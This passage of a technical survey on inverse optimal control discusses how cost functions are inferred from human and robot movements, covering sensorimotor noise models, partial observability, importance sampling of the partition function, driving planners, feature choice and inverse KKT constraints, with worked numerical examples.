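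Noisy muscles have a similar effect. Suppose a command u moves the wrist by u(1 + 0.2ε), where ε is standard Gaussian noise, so the typical error is a fifth of the command. If the future cost from the next step is V(x) = Px², this noise adds 0.04Pu² to its expected value, so a person minimizing cost makes smaller corrections. With a true cost of x² + 0.01u², the best gain falls from 0.990 to 0.953. If we fit a model without this noise, we mistake the smaller corrections for a dislike of effort and infer an effort weight of 0.052, about five times too high.

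A goal predictor could still work despite such errors, because a distorted cost can reproduce the average movement under the recorded conditions. The errors matter when someone wants to interpret the weights or predict movement under different conditions. The person in the first example would correct more in better lighting, but the fitted cost does not predict this.

### Acting on an estimate

*Predictive Inverse Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Systems* (Chen and Ziebart, 2015) extended the maximum entropy approach to people who do not fully know the state. In a linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, as before, but the agent observes only y = Dx + noise, where D determines what the agent can sense and the noise is Gaussian.

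Most of the exact solution still applies when sensing is imperfect. Given the observations so far, the state has a Gaussian distribution with mean x̂ and covariance S, both of which a Kalman filter computes exactly. The filter predicts the next state from the last estimate and the action, then corrects the prediction by a fixed fraction of the difference between the new observation and its predicted value. The expected value of xᵀPx is x̂ᵀPx̂ + tr(PS), and S does not depend on the actions, because moving differently does not make sensing more accurate. Uncertainty therefore adds only a constant to the value function. The backward recursion keeps the same matrices, and the policy is still Gaussian, with mean −Kx̂ in place of −Kx and the same covariance ½H⁻¹.

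Chen and Ziebart show that their method's predictions are closely connected to the optimal control laws for this setting. They report that the method improves estimates of behaviour on synthetic and real data when the agent's knowledge is incomplete. According to Straub and colleagues, it can estimate only costs that depend on the state, so it cannot estimate the weight on effort.

Evaluating such a policy on a recording requires x̂, and therefore the observations that produced it. A robot's log may contain these observations, but a person's observations and muscle commands stay inside the nervous system, so the experimenter has only the visible movement.

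### Noise that grows with the command

Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, use only the visible movement. Their model has linear dynamics and quadratic costs, but muscle noise grows in proportion to the command, and sensory noise in proportion to the state. The assumption about sensory noise follows Weber's law, which says that people judge large quantities less precisely than small ones.

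These two kinds of noise break the clean separation between estimating and acting. A large command now makes the next state harder to predict, so the best filter depends on the controller and the best controller on the filter. An algorithm that Emanuel Todorov published in 2005 approximates the solution by improving each in turn while holding the other fixed. Schultheis and colleagues use it to find the behaviour that a given set of weights implies, and then compute the probability of the recorded movement step by step:

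1. Start with a Gaussian distribution over what the person currently believes about the state.
2. Push this distribution through one time step, to get a joint distribution over the next true state and the person's next belief.
3. Replace the joint distribution by a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance.
4. Read off the density of the state that the recording shows next. This is one factor of the likelihood.
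5. Update the distribution over the person's belief in light of that state, and return to step 2.

The third step is the approximation. The person's command depends on an uncertain belief, and the muscle noise multiplies that command, so the result is a product of two random quantities and no longer Gaussian. In one dimension, suppose the experimenter's distribution over the person's estimate has mean m and variance s². With gain K and proportional noise σ, and no other noise, the next position has the variance

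K²s² + σ²K²(m² + s²)

For K = 0.6, σ = 0.2 and s = 1 centimetre, the model predicts a scatter of 0.6 centimetres when the person believes the wrist is 1 centimetre off the path, and 1.3 centimetres when they believe it is 10 centimetres off. A model with constant noise predicts the same scatter in both cases.

In this model, the person always chooses precisely, so one can infer only the ratios of the cost weights from behaviour. Schultheis and colleagues take the dynamics and noise levels as known and infer only the costs, because researchers often understand the dynamics and noise better than the costs.

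They tested the method on simulated single-joint reaches, where the unknown weights were on effort and on final velocity and acceleration. They did not compare it with a maximum entropy method. One baseline left out the noise that depends on commands and states. A second used constant noise set to the simulation's average level, which would be unknown for real data.

| Noise assumed when inferring the cost | Error of the fitted weights (root mean square, in logarithms) |
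|---|---|
| Grows with the command | 0.027 |
| Constant, at the true average level | 0.702 |
| No signal-dependent noise | 1.766 |

If these are natural logarithms, the full method's estimates were typically within 3% of the true weights, while those in the second row were off by a factor of two and those in the third by a factor of nearly six. The second row is more informative than the third because it shows that matching the average amount of noise is not enough to recover the weights accurately.

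The method also recovered the effort weight accurately in simulated eye movements, with few outliers, and in 2,000 randomly generated problems. Schultheis and colleagues also applied it to real reaches by a rhesus monkey, for which only the hand's position had been recorded. Movements simulated with the fitted weights looked like the monkey's, but because the monkey's true cost function is unknown, this comparison tests only the predictions, not the weights. *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models* (2022) studies the same class of models.

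### Curved dynamics and a reason to approach the light

The dynamics of a two-joint arm are nonlinear, and so is a person's perception of distance to a target. One approach in earlier work on such problems, which includes *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019), was to train a neural network to act well for every possible setting of the unknown parameters. Straub and colleagues object that this approach needs the person's motor commands as data and assumes a deterministic policy.

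Their 2023 method still tracks the person's belief through the movement, but makes each step tractable by linearising the dynamics and the model of sensing. Like Levine and Koltun's method, it linearises around the recorded trajectory, so each new set of weights needs only one backward pass for the controller and one forward pass for the filter. The linearisation needs commands as well as states, so the method estimates the commands that best explain each recorded step and uses them only for this purpose. The model also allows a maximum entropy policy, which adds imprecise choice to muscle and sensory noise as a source of variation.

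The baseline here is a maximum entropy method that uses a similar linearisation and the same guessed commands but does not model imperfect sensing. Straub and colleagues simulated 100 sets of parameters for each of four tasks, with 50 trajectories per set. The parameters were the weights on effort and final velocity and the noise levels of the muscles and senses. The table gives the median relative error.

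| Task | Method of Straub and colleagues | Maximum entropy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 41% | 382% |

These figures combine cost weights with noise levels. Even when it received the true commands, the baseline did worst on the noise levels, which it cannot properly represent, so the gap for the cost weights alone is probably smaller than the table suggests. All the data came from simulated agents that plan and estimate much as the method assumes, including in the two tasks modelled on human behaviour.

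A fifth test shows more clearly how an observer can misread an agent's goals. The agent has to reach a target in a room with a light at one side. It senses its own position with an error of 0.2 times its horizontal distance from the light, so it first walks towards the light, away from the target, and heads for the target once it knows where it is. An observer might conclude that the agent likes the light. The cost function therefore included a term c(x − 5)² for distance from the light at x = 5, and the true value of c was zero.

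Both methods identified the target correctly. Straub and colleagues' method also recovered a value of c close to zero and roughly the right amount of sensory noise. The baseline instead attributed the detour to a preference for the lit side of the room. If someone moved the light to the other wall, the baseline's cost would still send the agent to the side that used to be lit.

The method needs a parametric model of the dynamics and the senses, including the form of the noise. It also describes a belief by a single Gaussian, so it would probably do badly with someone who thinks a cup is in one of two places. Straub and colleagues also doubt that it scales to many unknown parameters, partly because different combinations may then explain the same movement. For example, imprecise choice and muscle noise could easily be confused. Only their patterns distinguish them, since the maximum entropy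 model predicts the most scatter in directions where errors add little to the cost function, while muscle noise grows with the command. Measuring a person's perception in a separate task before fitting the model would remove some of the ambiguity.

Repeatedly solving for optimal behaviour is the other bottleneck. Schultheis and colleagues needed about a second for each set of weights they tried, even in their small reaching task. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) uses neural networks that approximate the decision-maker to infer costs and beliefs, so the slow computation happens once, during training, rather than for every candidate cost.

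## Estimating the integral with wider sampling (since 2011)

A computer can estimate Z for any cost function it can evaluate by drawing trajectories at random from a distribution whose density q it knows. Importance sampling rests on the identity

Z = ∫ q(τ) · [exp(−C(τ))/q(τ)] dτ

so Z is the average of the weight w = exp(−C)/q over trajectories drawn from q. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that q produces some trajectories more often than others. The same weights give the expected features that each learning step needs:

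E[f] ≈ Σ wⱼ f(τⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

These formulas need neither a quadratic cost nor second derivatives, and they allow more than one good route. In the cup example, a quadratic fitted to demonstrations from both sides put the best path through the middle of the cup. If the software instead draws sideways distances from a Gaussian centred on the cup with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, about 2.5 weighted samples carry as much information under the true cost as one sample from the model. A few hundred weighted samples are enough to represent both routes and the high-cost region between them.

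### Why the choice of q decides everything

The best possible q is the model, exp(−C)/Z. Every importance weight then equals Z, so a single sample gives Z exactly. But nobody can draw from the model before solving the problem, and the model changes whenever the cost weights change.

A poor q wastes only a few samples in one dimension, but the waste multiplies with each added dimension. If the model and q are both Gaussian with the same centre, and q is s times as wide in each of d dimensions, it takes (s²/√(2s² − 1))ᵈ weighted samples from q to match one sample from the model.

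| Width of q relative to the model | Samples worth one, 10 dimensions | Samples worth one, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | no finite number | no finite number |
| 0.8 | 6.7 | 180 million |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | 6.3 | 100 million |
| 2 | 62 | about 9 × 10¹⁷ |

A sampling distribution q that is too narrow can be worse than one that is too wide. If its relative width is below about 0.71, the weights have infinite variance. Most estimates are then too low and look stable, until a rare sample from the edge of q gets a very large weight.

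Routes that q never samples are a different problem, because the sample weights can't be used to detect them. Suppose q is centred on the best path to the right of the cup, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. It matches the right-hand peak well, so the sample weights are fairly even, but only about one sample in 60,000 falls to the left of the cup's centre. The estimate of Z then normally leaves out half of the true value. A feature for passing on the left would be zero in all the samples, and if the demonstrations also pass on the right, that feature's weight would have no effect on the fit.

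### A fixed baseline policy (2011)

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sample from a policy that stays the same throughout learning. They start from a baseline policy, for instance one that picks actions uniformly at random, and call the distribution of its trajectories Q. They then look for the distribution P that is closest to Q in relative entropy, among those whose average features lie within a tolerance εᵢ of the demonstrated ones. The solution is

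P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(−C(τ))/Z

The tolerances become a penalty Σ εᵢ|θᵢ| on the weights. The L1 penalty in the 2013 sampling method is therefore also justified because it allows for having few demonstrations.

The method needs no model of the dynamics. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of their outcomes. If the software samples by running a policy π on the real system, the outcomes have the same probabilities under π as under the baseline, so they cancel in the weight. This leaves exp(−C) times the probability of the actions under the baseline, divided by their probability under π. If π is the baseline, the weight is exp(−C).

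In this model, the baseline Q is an explicitly chosen reference measure. The learned cost describes how the person differs from that baseline, so a different baseline would give different weights. Fits to unweighted samples use a model of the same form, but the sampling density unintentionally takes the place of Q. With random dynamics, the factor exp(−C) also changes the probabilities of the outcomes, so the model can make low-cost outcomes more likely than they are in the real system, as the 2008 formula does.

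Boularias and colleagues tested the method on a 50-by-50 grid where each move failed 30% of the time and led to a random neighbouring square. With ten demonstrations and only ten random trajectories, it learned a reward similar to the true one. A maximum entropy method that first learned the dynamics did not recover the high reward at the goal, because its learned model was inaccurate.

Their continuous test was a game in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. They recorded 17 human movements, used ten as demonstrations, and described the movements with 290 features. Once the method had 1,000 sampled trajectories, the policy found with the learned reward caught the ball every time. But one feature was whether the ball was in the cup, which was also the test of success. The policy search also started from slightly altered recordings of people playing, so the result is weak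 evidence of how well the reward guides a search that starts farther away.

### A sampler that follows the cost (2016)

Finn, Levine and Abbeel's *Guided Cost Learning* moves q towards the model as the cost changes. Here q comes from a controller that draws each action from a Gaussian whose mean depends linearly on the state, with different coefficients at each time step. One round has four steps:

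1. Run the current controller on the robot and add the recorded trajectories to the sample set.
2. Use all the samples collected so far, with their importance weights, to improve the cost.
3. Fit linear dynamics to the latest trajectories, separately for each time step.
4. Improve the controller under the new cost with a linear-quadratic backward pass, and limit how far its trajectory distribution may move.

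In step 4, the controller minimises its expected cost minus its entropy. If its form is unrestricted, the best distribution is exp(−C)/Z, the ideal q. Because the samples come from several successive controllers, the weight uses the average of their densities. Finn and colleagues also add demonstrations to the samples and estimate their density by fitting a Gaussian. Without the demonstrations, the objective often decreased without limit with small batches.

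They checked the weights on a point mass with a known answer, using 40 demonstrations from four Gaussian trajectory distributions. With importance weights, the learned trajectories had nearly the same mean and variance as the true ones. Without the weights, the mean was similar but the variance was much too large. Without the entropy term in step 4, the variance was zero. Predicting how widely people's movements vary therefore requires both the weights and the entropy term.

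The simulated tasks were to move around obstacles in a plane, to reach past obstacles with a three-link arm, and to insert a peg into a hole with a seven-joint arm. The costs were neural networks with about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters, which need special penalties to prevent overfitting. Finn and colleagues compared their method with the relative entropy method and the 2013 method of Kalakrishnan and colleagues, after extending both to neural costs. Their method could generally learn harder tasks. Giving the older methods more samples mostly didn't help, because every new sample came from the same distribution. The demonstrations came from the same kind of policy optimiser that the new method uses, which may have favoured it.

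People guided one arm of a PR2, a two-armed research robot, through 20 to 30 demonstrations of each of two tasks. In the first, the robot had to put a plate gently into a slot of a dish rack. With a hand-written cost function, it had moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. In the second, it had to pour almonds into a cup that it could locate only through its camera. The table gives the success rate, which for pouring is the share of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup.

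| Task and form of the cost | Relative entropy method | Guided cost learning, controller trained along with the cost | Guided cost learning, new controller for the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, quadratic in the state | 0% | 0% | not tested |

On the dish task, both methods used a neural network cost function and about the same number of samples (100 for the older method and 90 for the new one), so the difference in their performance is good evidence that adapting the sampling distribution q matters. The pouring results show that a robot can learn a task without learning a cost function that works in other settings. In such cases, Finn and colleagues recommend keeping the controller and discarding the cost function.

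The estimates of Z on the real arm were almost certainly inaccurate. Each motion had seven torques at 100 time steps. If q were only 10% too wide in each of these 700 dimensions, about 45,000 samples would be worth one drawn from the correct distribution, and Finn and colleagues used 75 to 130. The method probably works because the samples show what the robot currently does wrong. Raising the cost of those motions is useful even if the proportions are wrong. However, the scale of the learned cost is an unreliable measure of how consistently the person chose.

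### Trajectories from Langevin dynamics (2019)

Learning requires only expected features, so one can avoid importance weights by drawing trajectories from the model itself. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, by Yifei Xu, Jianwen Xie and colleagues, does this with Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to gradient descent:

u ← u − ½δ²∇C(u) + δz

Here u is the list of all actions, δ is the step size, and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient moves u towards low costs, while the noise keeps it from settling at the minimum. After many small steps, u has approximately the density exp(−C)/Z. The method differentiates the cost through the known dynamics and needs no policy.

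Unlike the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler in the pedestrian model, this procedure never rejects a sample, so the finite step size δ leaves an error. For a quadratic cost with curvature h, the samples have variance 1/(h(1 − δ²h/4)). In the throttle example, where the curvature is 100, steps of 0.1 give a variance of 0.0133 instead of the correct 0.01, and steps of 0.2 make the samples diverge.

With too few steps, the samples still depend on where the chain started. The driving experiments used 64 steps. With δ = 0.1, the starting point's influence fades over about 200/h steps in a direction with curvature h, so 64 steps are too few where h is below about 3. Crossing a hump of height 8 from one good route to another takes on the order of e⁸, or about 3,000, times as long as moving around within one basin. A chain of 64 steps will therefore normally end on the same side of an obstacle as it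 started.

Xu, Xie and colleagues tested the method on two sets of highway recordings, one from a self-driving car in Massachusetts and one from dense traffic on US-101 in California. The cost function was a weighted sum of ten features, such as the distances to the lane centre and the nearest obstacle. The table shows the typical error of the predicted position, in metres.

| Method | Massachusetts, after 3 s | US-101, after 4 s |
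|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.02 | 4.92 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.99 | 4.53 |
| Lowest-cost trajectory, linear-quadratic solver | 0.79 | 1.87 |
| Lowest-cost trajectory, gradient descent | 0.66 | 2.14 |
| Langevin samples, average error | 0.64 | 1.86 |

The paper attributes the Laplace method's poor result to an approximation too inaccurate for such a complex cost. The rows in between make that explanation doubtful. The two versions that use a single optimised trajectory leave out the spread of the distribution, yet the better of them on each road comes within 4% of the Langevin result, so sampling accounts for little of the improvement. The Laplace fit barely beat the assumption that cars keep a constant velocity, so it may have failed for another reason, such as noisy demonstrations with a poorly behaved Hessian. All the methods were given the other cars' true future positions,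 which makes the errors lower than they would be in real driving.

Training took roughly two hours with Langevin sampling and 40 minutes with the Laplace method. A neural network that proposes starting trajectories can save some of this time. It learns from the trajectories that the Langevin steps produce from its proposals. With this network, 8 Langevin steps gave the same error as 32 steps without it.

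### Candidate trajectories from a driving planner (2019 to 2022)

A self-driving car's planner already generates many possible trajectories and picks the best. *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) uses these candidates as the sample set. At every planning cycle, a graphics processor tries many accelerations and steering angles, discards redundant poor options, and returns about 4,000 trajectories that include lane changes, swerves and emergency stops. Z is the sum of exp(−C) over this set. The human drive is seldom in the set, so the method uses the candidate closest to it as the demonstration, and skips the cycle if even that candidate is too far away.

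Rosbach and colleagues learned 12 weights on straight and curvy roads without other traffic, then measured the distance between the planner's chosen trajectory and the human one. Starting from random weights, learning reduced the mean distance by 73% on the straight segment and 43% on the curvy one. Starting from expert-tuned weights, the reductions were 22% and 4%. The learned weights matched or beat the expert's, which is useful because tuning by hand is tedious.

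The sum does not divide by q, so the planner's sampling bias becomes part of the model. If a planner generates three lane changes for every trajectory that stays in lane, and all have the same cost, the model predicts a lane change 75% of the time. The fit will compensate by raising the cost of lane changes. A car that uses the same planner might still drive well, but the weights would not carry over to a planner that samples differently. The discarding step also depends on the weights in use when the planner ran, so trajectories that scored poorly under those weights are missing from the sum later.

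Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, try to remove this bias. Their sampler finds collision-free paths, smooths them so a car can follow them, and varies the speed along each. Where two cars meet, it generates speeds for going first and for giving way, so the set always includes both options. Wu and colleagues then divide the space of feature values into bins and resample until each bin holds roughly the same number of trajectories.

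This resampling does not recover the original integral. If twice as many possible trajectories have one combination of features as another, the integral counts the first combination twice as heavily, while the resampled sum counts both equally. In effect, Wu and colleagues choose a reference measure that is uniform over features instead of over actions. Resampling improved predictions for cars driving freely, where the mean distance from the true trajectory fell from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. For cars merging into a roundabout, the true trajectories became more likely under the model, but the mean distance rose slightly, from 0.067 to 0.072 metres.

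They compared their method with three others on recordings from roundabouts, and then on roads with a different layout. Errors are mean distances in metres, and the last column gives training times for free driving and for merging.

| Method | Free driving | Free driving, new road | Merging | Merging, new road | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 6 and 5 |
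| Laplace approximation | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 60 and 90 |
| Single optimal trajectory | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1,800 and 1,260 |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 | 40 and 30 |

The Laplace method does nearly as well on free driving, where one smooth manoeuvre dominates. Its error is twice as large for merging, where a driver can go first or give way. This fits the idea that covering both options helps, although the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The results for guided cost learning are weak evidence about its sampling method, because it learned a neural cost from raw trajectories with as few as 80 examples, while the others received hand-made features.

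Wu and colleagues' method is fast because it draws its samples only once, in about a minute, and then needs only arithmetic each time the weights change. The single-trajectory method has to plan again for every demonstration at every step. The Laplace method's long run times are harder to explain. Wu and colleagues attribute them to the gradients and Hessians, but when the cost is linear in the features, a program needs to compute the features' gradients and Hessians only once.

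Every sample is free of collisions, so the learned cost might not penalise a crash, and any planner that uses it has to rule out collisions separately. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) likewise fits a linear cost to a set of candidate trajectories, and predicts how other road users would react to each candidate before scoring it.

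### Matching shorter stretches (2022)

Sampling becomes easier if the trajectories are shorter. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to local comparisons, but they compare short stretches of a motion where the 2013 method compared whole trajectories with their close variations. At each time t, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw control sequences of K steps from a Gaussian around the current plan, and simulate each from the current state.
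2. Weight each sequence by exp(−S/λ − Σ uₖᵀΣε⁻¹vₖ), where S is the cost of the states it visits, uₖ the planned control, vₖ the sampled one and Σε the covariance of the control noise.
3. Adjust the cost so that the demonstrated stretch from time t becomes cheaper relative to the weighted samples.
4. Replace the plan by the weighted average of the sequences, carry out its first control, and move on one step.

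The second term in the exponent corrects for sampling around the plan rather than around zero control, where the reference distribution is centred. The method assumes the cost of effort is inversely proportional to the noise, as in path integral control, and learns only the cost of states, so it can learn from recordings that contain no actions. It needs a simulator that it can restart from any state, but no formula for the dynamics.

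Shortening the horizon greatly reduces the variance. For a seven-joint arm, 10 steps have 70 dimensions and 100 steps have 700. If q is 10% too wide in each dimension, it takes about 3 samples to match one from the target distribution over the short horizon, and about 45,000 over the long one. But the samples give no information about consequences beyond K steps. If the cup is 20 steps away, a 10-step horizon leaves out the reason the wrist has begun to turn.

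Xu and colleagues prove that if the mismatch within every stretch stays below a fixed level, the difference between the states that the controller and the expert visit grows at most linearly with the duration of the task. When a controller just copies the expert's actions, the error can grow with the square of the duration. But their measure of difference cannot exceed 1, so for a task of 1,000 steps the bound is informative only if the mismatch in each stretch is tiny. They report that the method outperformed several leading algorithms in most instances on simulated benchmarks, including a four-legged walker with 111 state variables.

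### A few planned trajectories (2025)

Mehrdad and colleagues go furthest in reducing the number of samples. Their method begins with one demonstration and one trajectory planned under small, equal weights, and then repeats three steps:

1. Find the change of weights Δθ that makes the demonstration most probable relative to the trajectories in the set, with penalties on large changes.
2. Plan a trajectory with the weights θ + αΔθ, starting with α = 1. Accept the change if the planned trajectory comes closer to the demonstration in its features, or sufficiently closer in its cost. Otherwise divide α by 4 and plan again, up to ten times.
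3. Add the accepted trajectory to the set, and drop the oldest ones.

In step 1, each trajectory enters Z as γᵢ exp(−Δθ·(fᵢ − f̃)), where fᵢ are its features and f̃ those of the demonstration. The factor γᵢ is exp(−θ·(fᵢ − f̃)), so trajectories with a high cost under the current weights θ contribute little to Z. Mehrdad and colleagues compare γᵢ with an importance weight, but it is not divided by a sampling density. Multiplying the two exponentials gives exp(−(θ + Δθ)·(fᵢ − f̃)), which is the ordinary term, without importance weighting, for the new weights θ + Δθ. The important changes are therefore the source of the samples and the test in step 2.

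In their experiments, the set held only the latest planned trajectory. The estimate of Z then has two terms, and the probability of the demonstration depends only on the difference in cost between the two trajectories. That probability is 88% if the planned trajectory's cost is 2 units higher than the demonstration's and 12% if it is 2 units lower. The gradient of this likelihood points in the same direction as the update that uses a single most likely trajectory, so the method is closer to that update than to an estimate of the integral. Like that update, it cannot reliably determine the overall scale of the weights. Penalties on changing the weights kept them small for the point mass, and fixed limits did so for the arm.

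The step test rejects a change if the new plan moves away from the demonstration on both measures. This helps prevent the jumps between local minima that were a problem in Byravan and colleagues' search. On the point-mass task with four obstacles, a version that lacked the step test, the penalties and the extra comparisons of shortened trajectories failed completely. Adding the parts back improved the result, but only the full version reliably reached the target without collisions.

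In an earlier table, this method's planned trajectories had lower costs than those of two older methods on every task. The next table adds the amount of computation for the seven-joint arm and the results of a test in which Mehrdad and colleagues moved the obstacles and the goal after learning. The last column gives the plan's true cost as a multiple of the lowest cost.

| Method | Trajectories in total | Time (s) | Cost in the rearranged scene |
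|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed local samples (2010) | 20 | 100 | 2.08 (missed target) |
| Growing set (Aghasadeghi and Bretl) | 55 | 51 | 2.16 |
| New method | 14 | 22 | 2.00 |

The time savings are specific to these implementations. On the point mass, the method with fixed samples was the fastest of the three, but its plans were much worse. In the rearranged scene, a lower cost did not reliably mean a better plan. An arm that never reached the target scored better than one that did. The plan with the lowest true cost hit the obstacles, because Mehrdad and colleagues had tuned that cost for the original scene, while the new method's plan avoided the obstacles.

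Every demonstration in these tests was an optimal trajectory from the same solver that the method uses to plan. If the demonstrations were recordings of people, there may be no single planned trajectory that matches their average features, and the step test would then reject changes that bring the weights closer to their true values. The solver also finds only one local optimum for each set of weights. If its trajectories always pass to the right of the cup, the set will never contain one that passes to the left, however many problems the solver is given.

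## Choosing the features and the form of the cost (since 2012)

A method can learn only the preferences that its cost function can represent, however well it handles the partition function. If the cost is a linear combination of features, the researcher's choice of features determines which preferences those are.

### Common features and their derivatives

Costs for continuous motion usually penalise the movement itself (squared velocity, acceleration, jerk or torque), the distance from a goal or lane centre, and closeness to obstacles or people. Gaussian bumps at fixed places can represent preferences about locations that no other feature describes. For positions pₜ recorded every d seconds, three typical features are:

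- squared acceleration, Σ |pₜ₊₁ − 2pₜ + pₜ₋₁|²/d³
- squared lane error, Σ (yₜ − y_lane)² d, where yₜ is the sideways position
- a Gaussian bump of width s around a point m, Σ exp(−|pₜ − m|²/(2s²)) d

The powers of d make each sum approximate an integral over time, so recording more often hardly changes the sum. All three sums have derivatives of every order, so they suit the Laplace approximation. The distance to the nearest obstacle is less suitable because it has a kink wherever two obstacles are equally near.

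The choice of movement penalty affects the predicted motion. For example, if a hand has to cover a fixed distance in a fixed time and only one penalty applies, that penalty determines how the hand moves.

| Penalty | Conditions at both ends | Peak speed divided by average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared velocity | position | 1 |
| Squared acceleration | position, zero velocity | 1.5 |
| Squared jerk | position, zero velocity and acceleration | 1.875 |

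A researcher can include all three penalties and determine their weights by fitting the data. According to Englert and colleagues, Albrecht and others found in 2011 that a combination of such penalties described human arm movements best.

### Softening a threshold

The count of time steps that the wrist spends within 5 centimetres of the cup was unusable for the Laplace approximation because its slope is zero almost everywhere. A smooth step repairs this:

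s(r) = 1/(1 + exp((r − 5)/w))

Here r is the distance in centimetres, and w sets how gradually the feature changes. The last column of the table gives the weight on the soft step that makes 8 centimetres the best distance when combined with the detour cost from the earlier cup example, 0.05r².

| Width w (cm) | Value at 4 cm | Value at 8 cm | Slope at 8 cm | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.0000003 | −0.0000015 | 520,000 |
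| 1 | 0.73 | 0.05 | −0.045 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.27 | −0.066 | 12 |

A very narrow soft step is smooth in theory but almost as useless as the hard one. A wide step gives a good slope but barely distinguishes 4 centimetres from 8. The width also changes the learned weight, so the weight means little unless the researcher also reports the width. The soft step curves downwards inside the threshold, so a demonstration that comes too close to the cup can make the Hessian unusable.

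Methods that compare whole trajectories, such as the graph method of Byravan and colleagues, can keep the hard threshold if some of those trajectories fall on each side of it. But a hard threshold at 5 centimetres cannot explain why someone passes at 8 centimetres, because with any large enough weight the best path runs just outside 5 centimetres.

### Scale and correlation

Changing a feature's units does not change the predictions of an exact maximum-likelihood fit, because the weight can change to compensate. The earlier fit with a weight of 0.125 on squared displacement in square centimetres becomes a fit with a weight of 1,250 in square metres, and both make the same predictions. But the gradient becomes 10,000 times smaller and the weight has to move 10,000 times as far, so plain gradient steps with the same step size would be 100 million times too slow. A penalty on the size of the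 weights would also become 10,000 times as strong. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation over a set of sampled trajectories avoids both problems.

Correlated features are harder to deal with. Suppose that a laptop stood beside the cup in all 50 demonstrations, and that one feature measures closeness to the cup and another closeness to the laptop. Each has a standard deviation of 1 under the model, their correlation is 0.98, and both true weights are 1. The second derivative of the log likelihood is minus the covariance matrix of the features, which gives these standard errors for n demonstrations and a correlation of ρ:

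- for the sum of the weights, √(2/(n(1 + ρ))) = 0.14
- for their difference, √(2/(n(1 − ρ))) = 1.41

The demonstrations therefore determine the sum of the two weights well but reveal almost nothing about their difference. Changing the weights from 1 and 1 to 1.7 and 0.3 lowers the total log likelihood of the 50 demonstrations by only about 0.5. The two costs are almost the same near the demonstrations, but if someone takes the laptop away, one penalises closeness to the cup nearly six times as heavily as the other.

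An L1 penalty, like the one Kalakrishnan and colleagues used, shortens the list of features but does not identify which of two near-duplicates the person cares about. If the features are exact copies, every split of a positive total weight between them has the same penalty, so the solver's starting point may determine the result. If one feature is 1.01 times the other, the penalty puts all the weight on the larger one, because it achieves the same effect with a weight about 1% smaller. A penalty on the squared weights would split the total almost evenly, but the data don't support that split any better.

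Recording ten new demonstrations with the cup alone would reduce the standard error of the cup's weight from 0.71 to 0.29, if closeness to the cup varied as much as before. Recording another 50 with both objects in place would reduce it only to 0.50.

### When a surface holds the motion in place

The gradient of an unconstrained cost is zero at its minimum, but a surface or a grip can hold a motion at a point where the gradient is not zero. For example, a person wiping a table may press down as if aiming for a point 1 centimetre below the surface. If z is the hand's height above the table in centimetres, the cost of height is w(z + 1)², but the table keeps z at zero. The slope there is 2w, however skilled the person is.

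If the researcher left out the table, Levine and Koltun's log-likelihood for these demonstrations would be −w + ½ log(2w) plus a constant. This is largest at w = 0.5, so the estimated weight would be 0.5 whatever the real weight is. The fitted model would predict hand positions scattered around a point inside the table, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre.

*Inverse KKT* includes the constraints in the fit. The name refers to the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which hold at an optimum under constraints. One of them requires the slope of the cost to balance the push of every binding constraint:

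g + J_cᵀλ = 0

Here g is the gradient of the cost, J_c contains the derivatives of the binding constraints, and the multipliers λ say how strongly each constraint pushes. In the wiping example, the size of the multiplier is 2w. A recording of positions shows which constraints were binding but not the multipliers, so the method has to infer them together with the weights:

1. For any given weights, choose the multipliers that cancel as much of the gradient as possible. The least-squares solution is λ = −(J_cJ_cᵀ)⁻¹J_cg.
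2. Put this solution back into the condition. What remains is the part of the gradient that points along the surface.
3. Find non-negative weights, with a sum of at least one, that make the squared length of this remainder as small as possible.

For a weighted sum of squared features, the gradient is linear in the weights, so the last step is a quadratic program. Suppose the hand's sideways position x has the cost a(x − 1)² + bx², and the demonstration is at x = 0.8 and z = 0. The remainder is 1.6b − 0.4a, which is zero when a = 4b, the correct ratio, and pressing no longer distorts this ratio.

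The weight w on pressing has dropped out, so the researcher cannot infer it from positions alone. This can cause trouble because setting a and b to zero and w to one also satisfies the conditions perfectly. Any feature that is zero throughout the demonstrations can take up all the weight in the same way, so the researcher has to leave such features out or fix their weights separately. Step 1 also ignores the sign of the multipliers, so the formula allows a table to pull a hand down, although a real table can only push it up. This does not matter for contacts that the demonstrator maintains deliberately, which Englert and colleagues treat as equality constraints.

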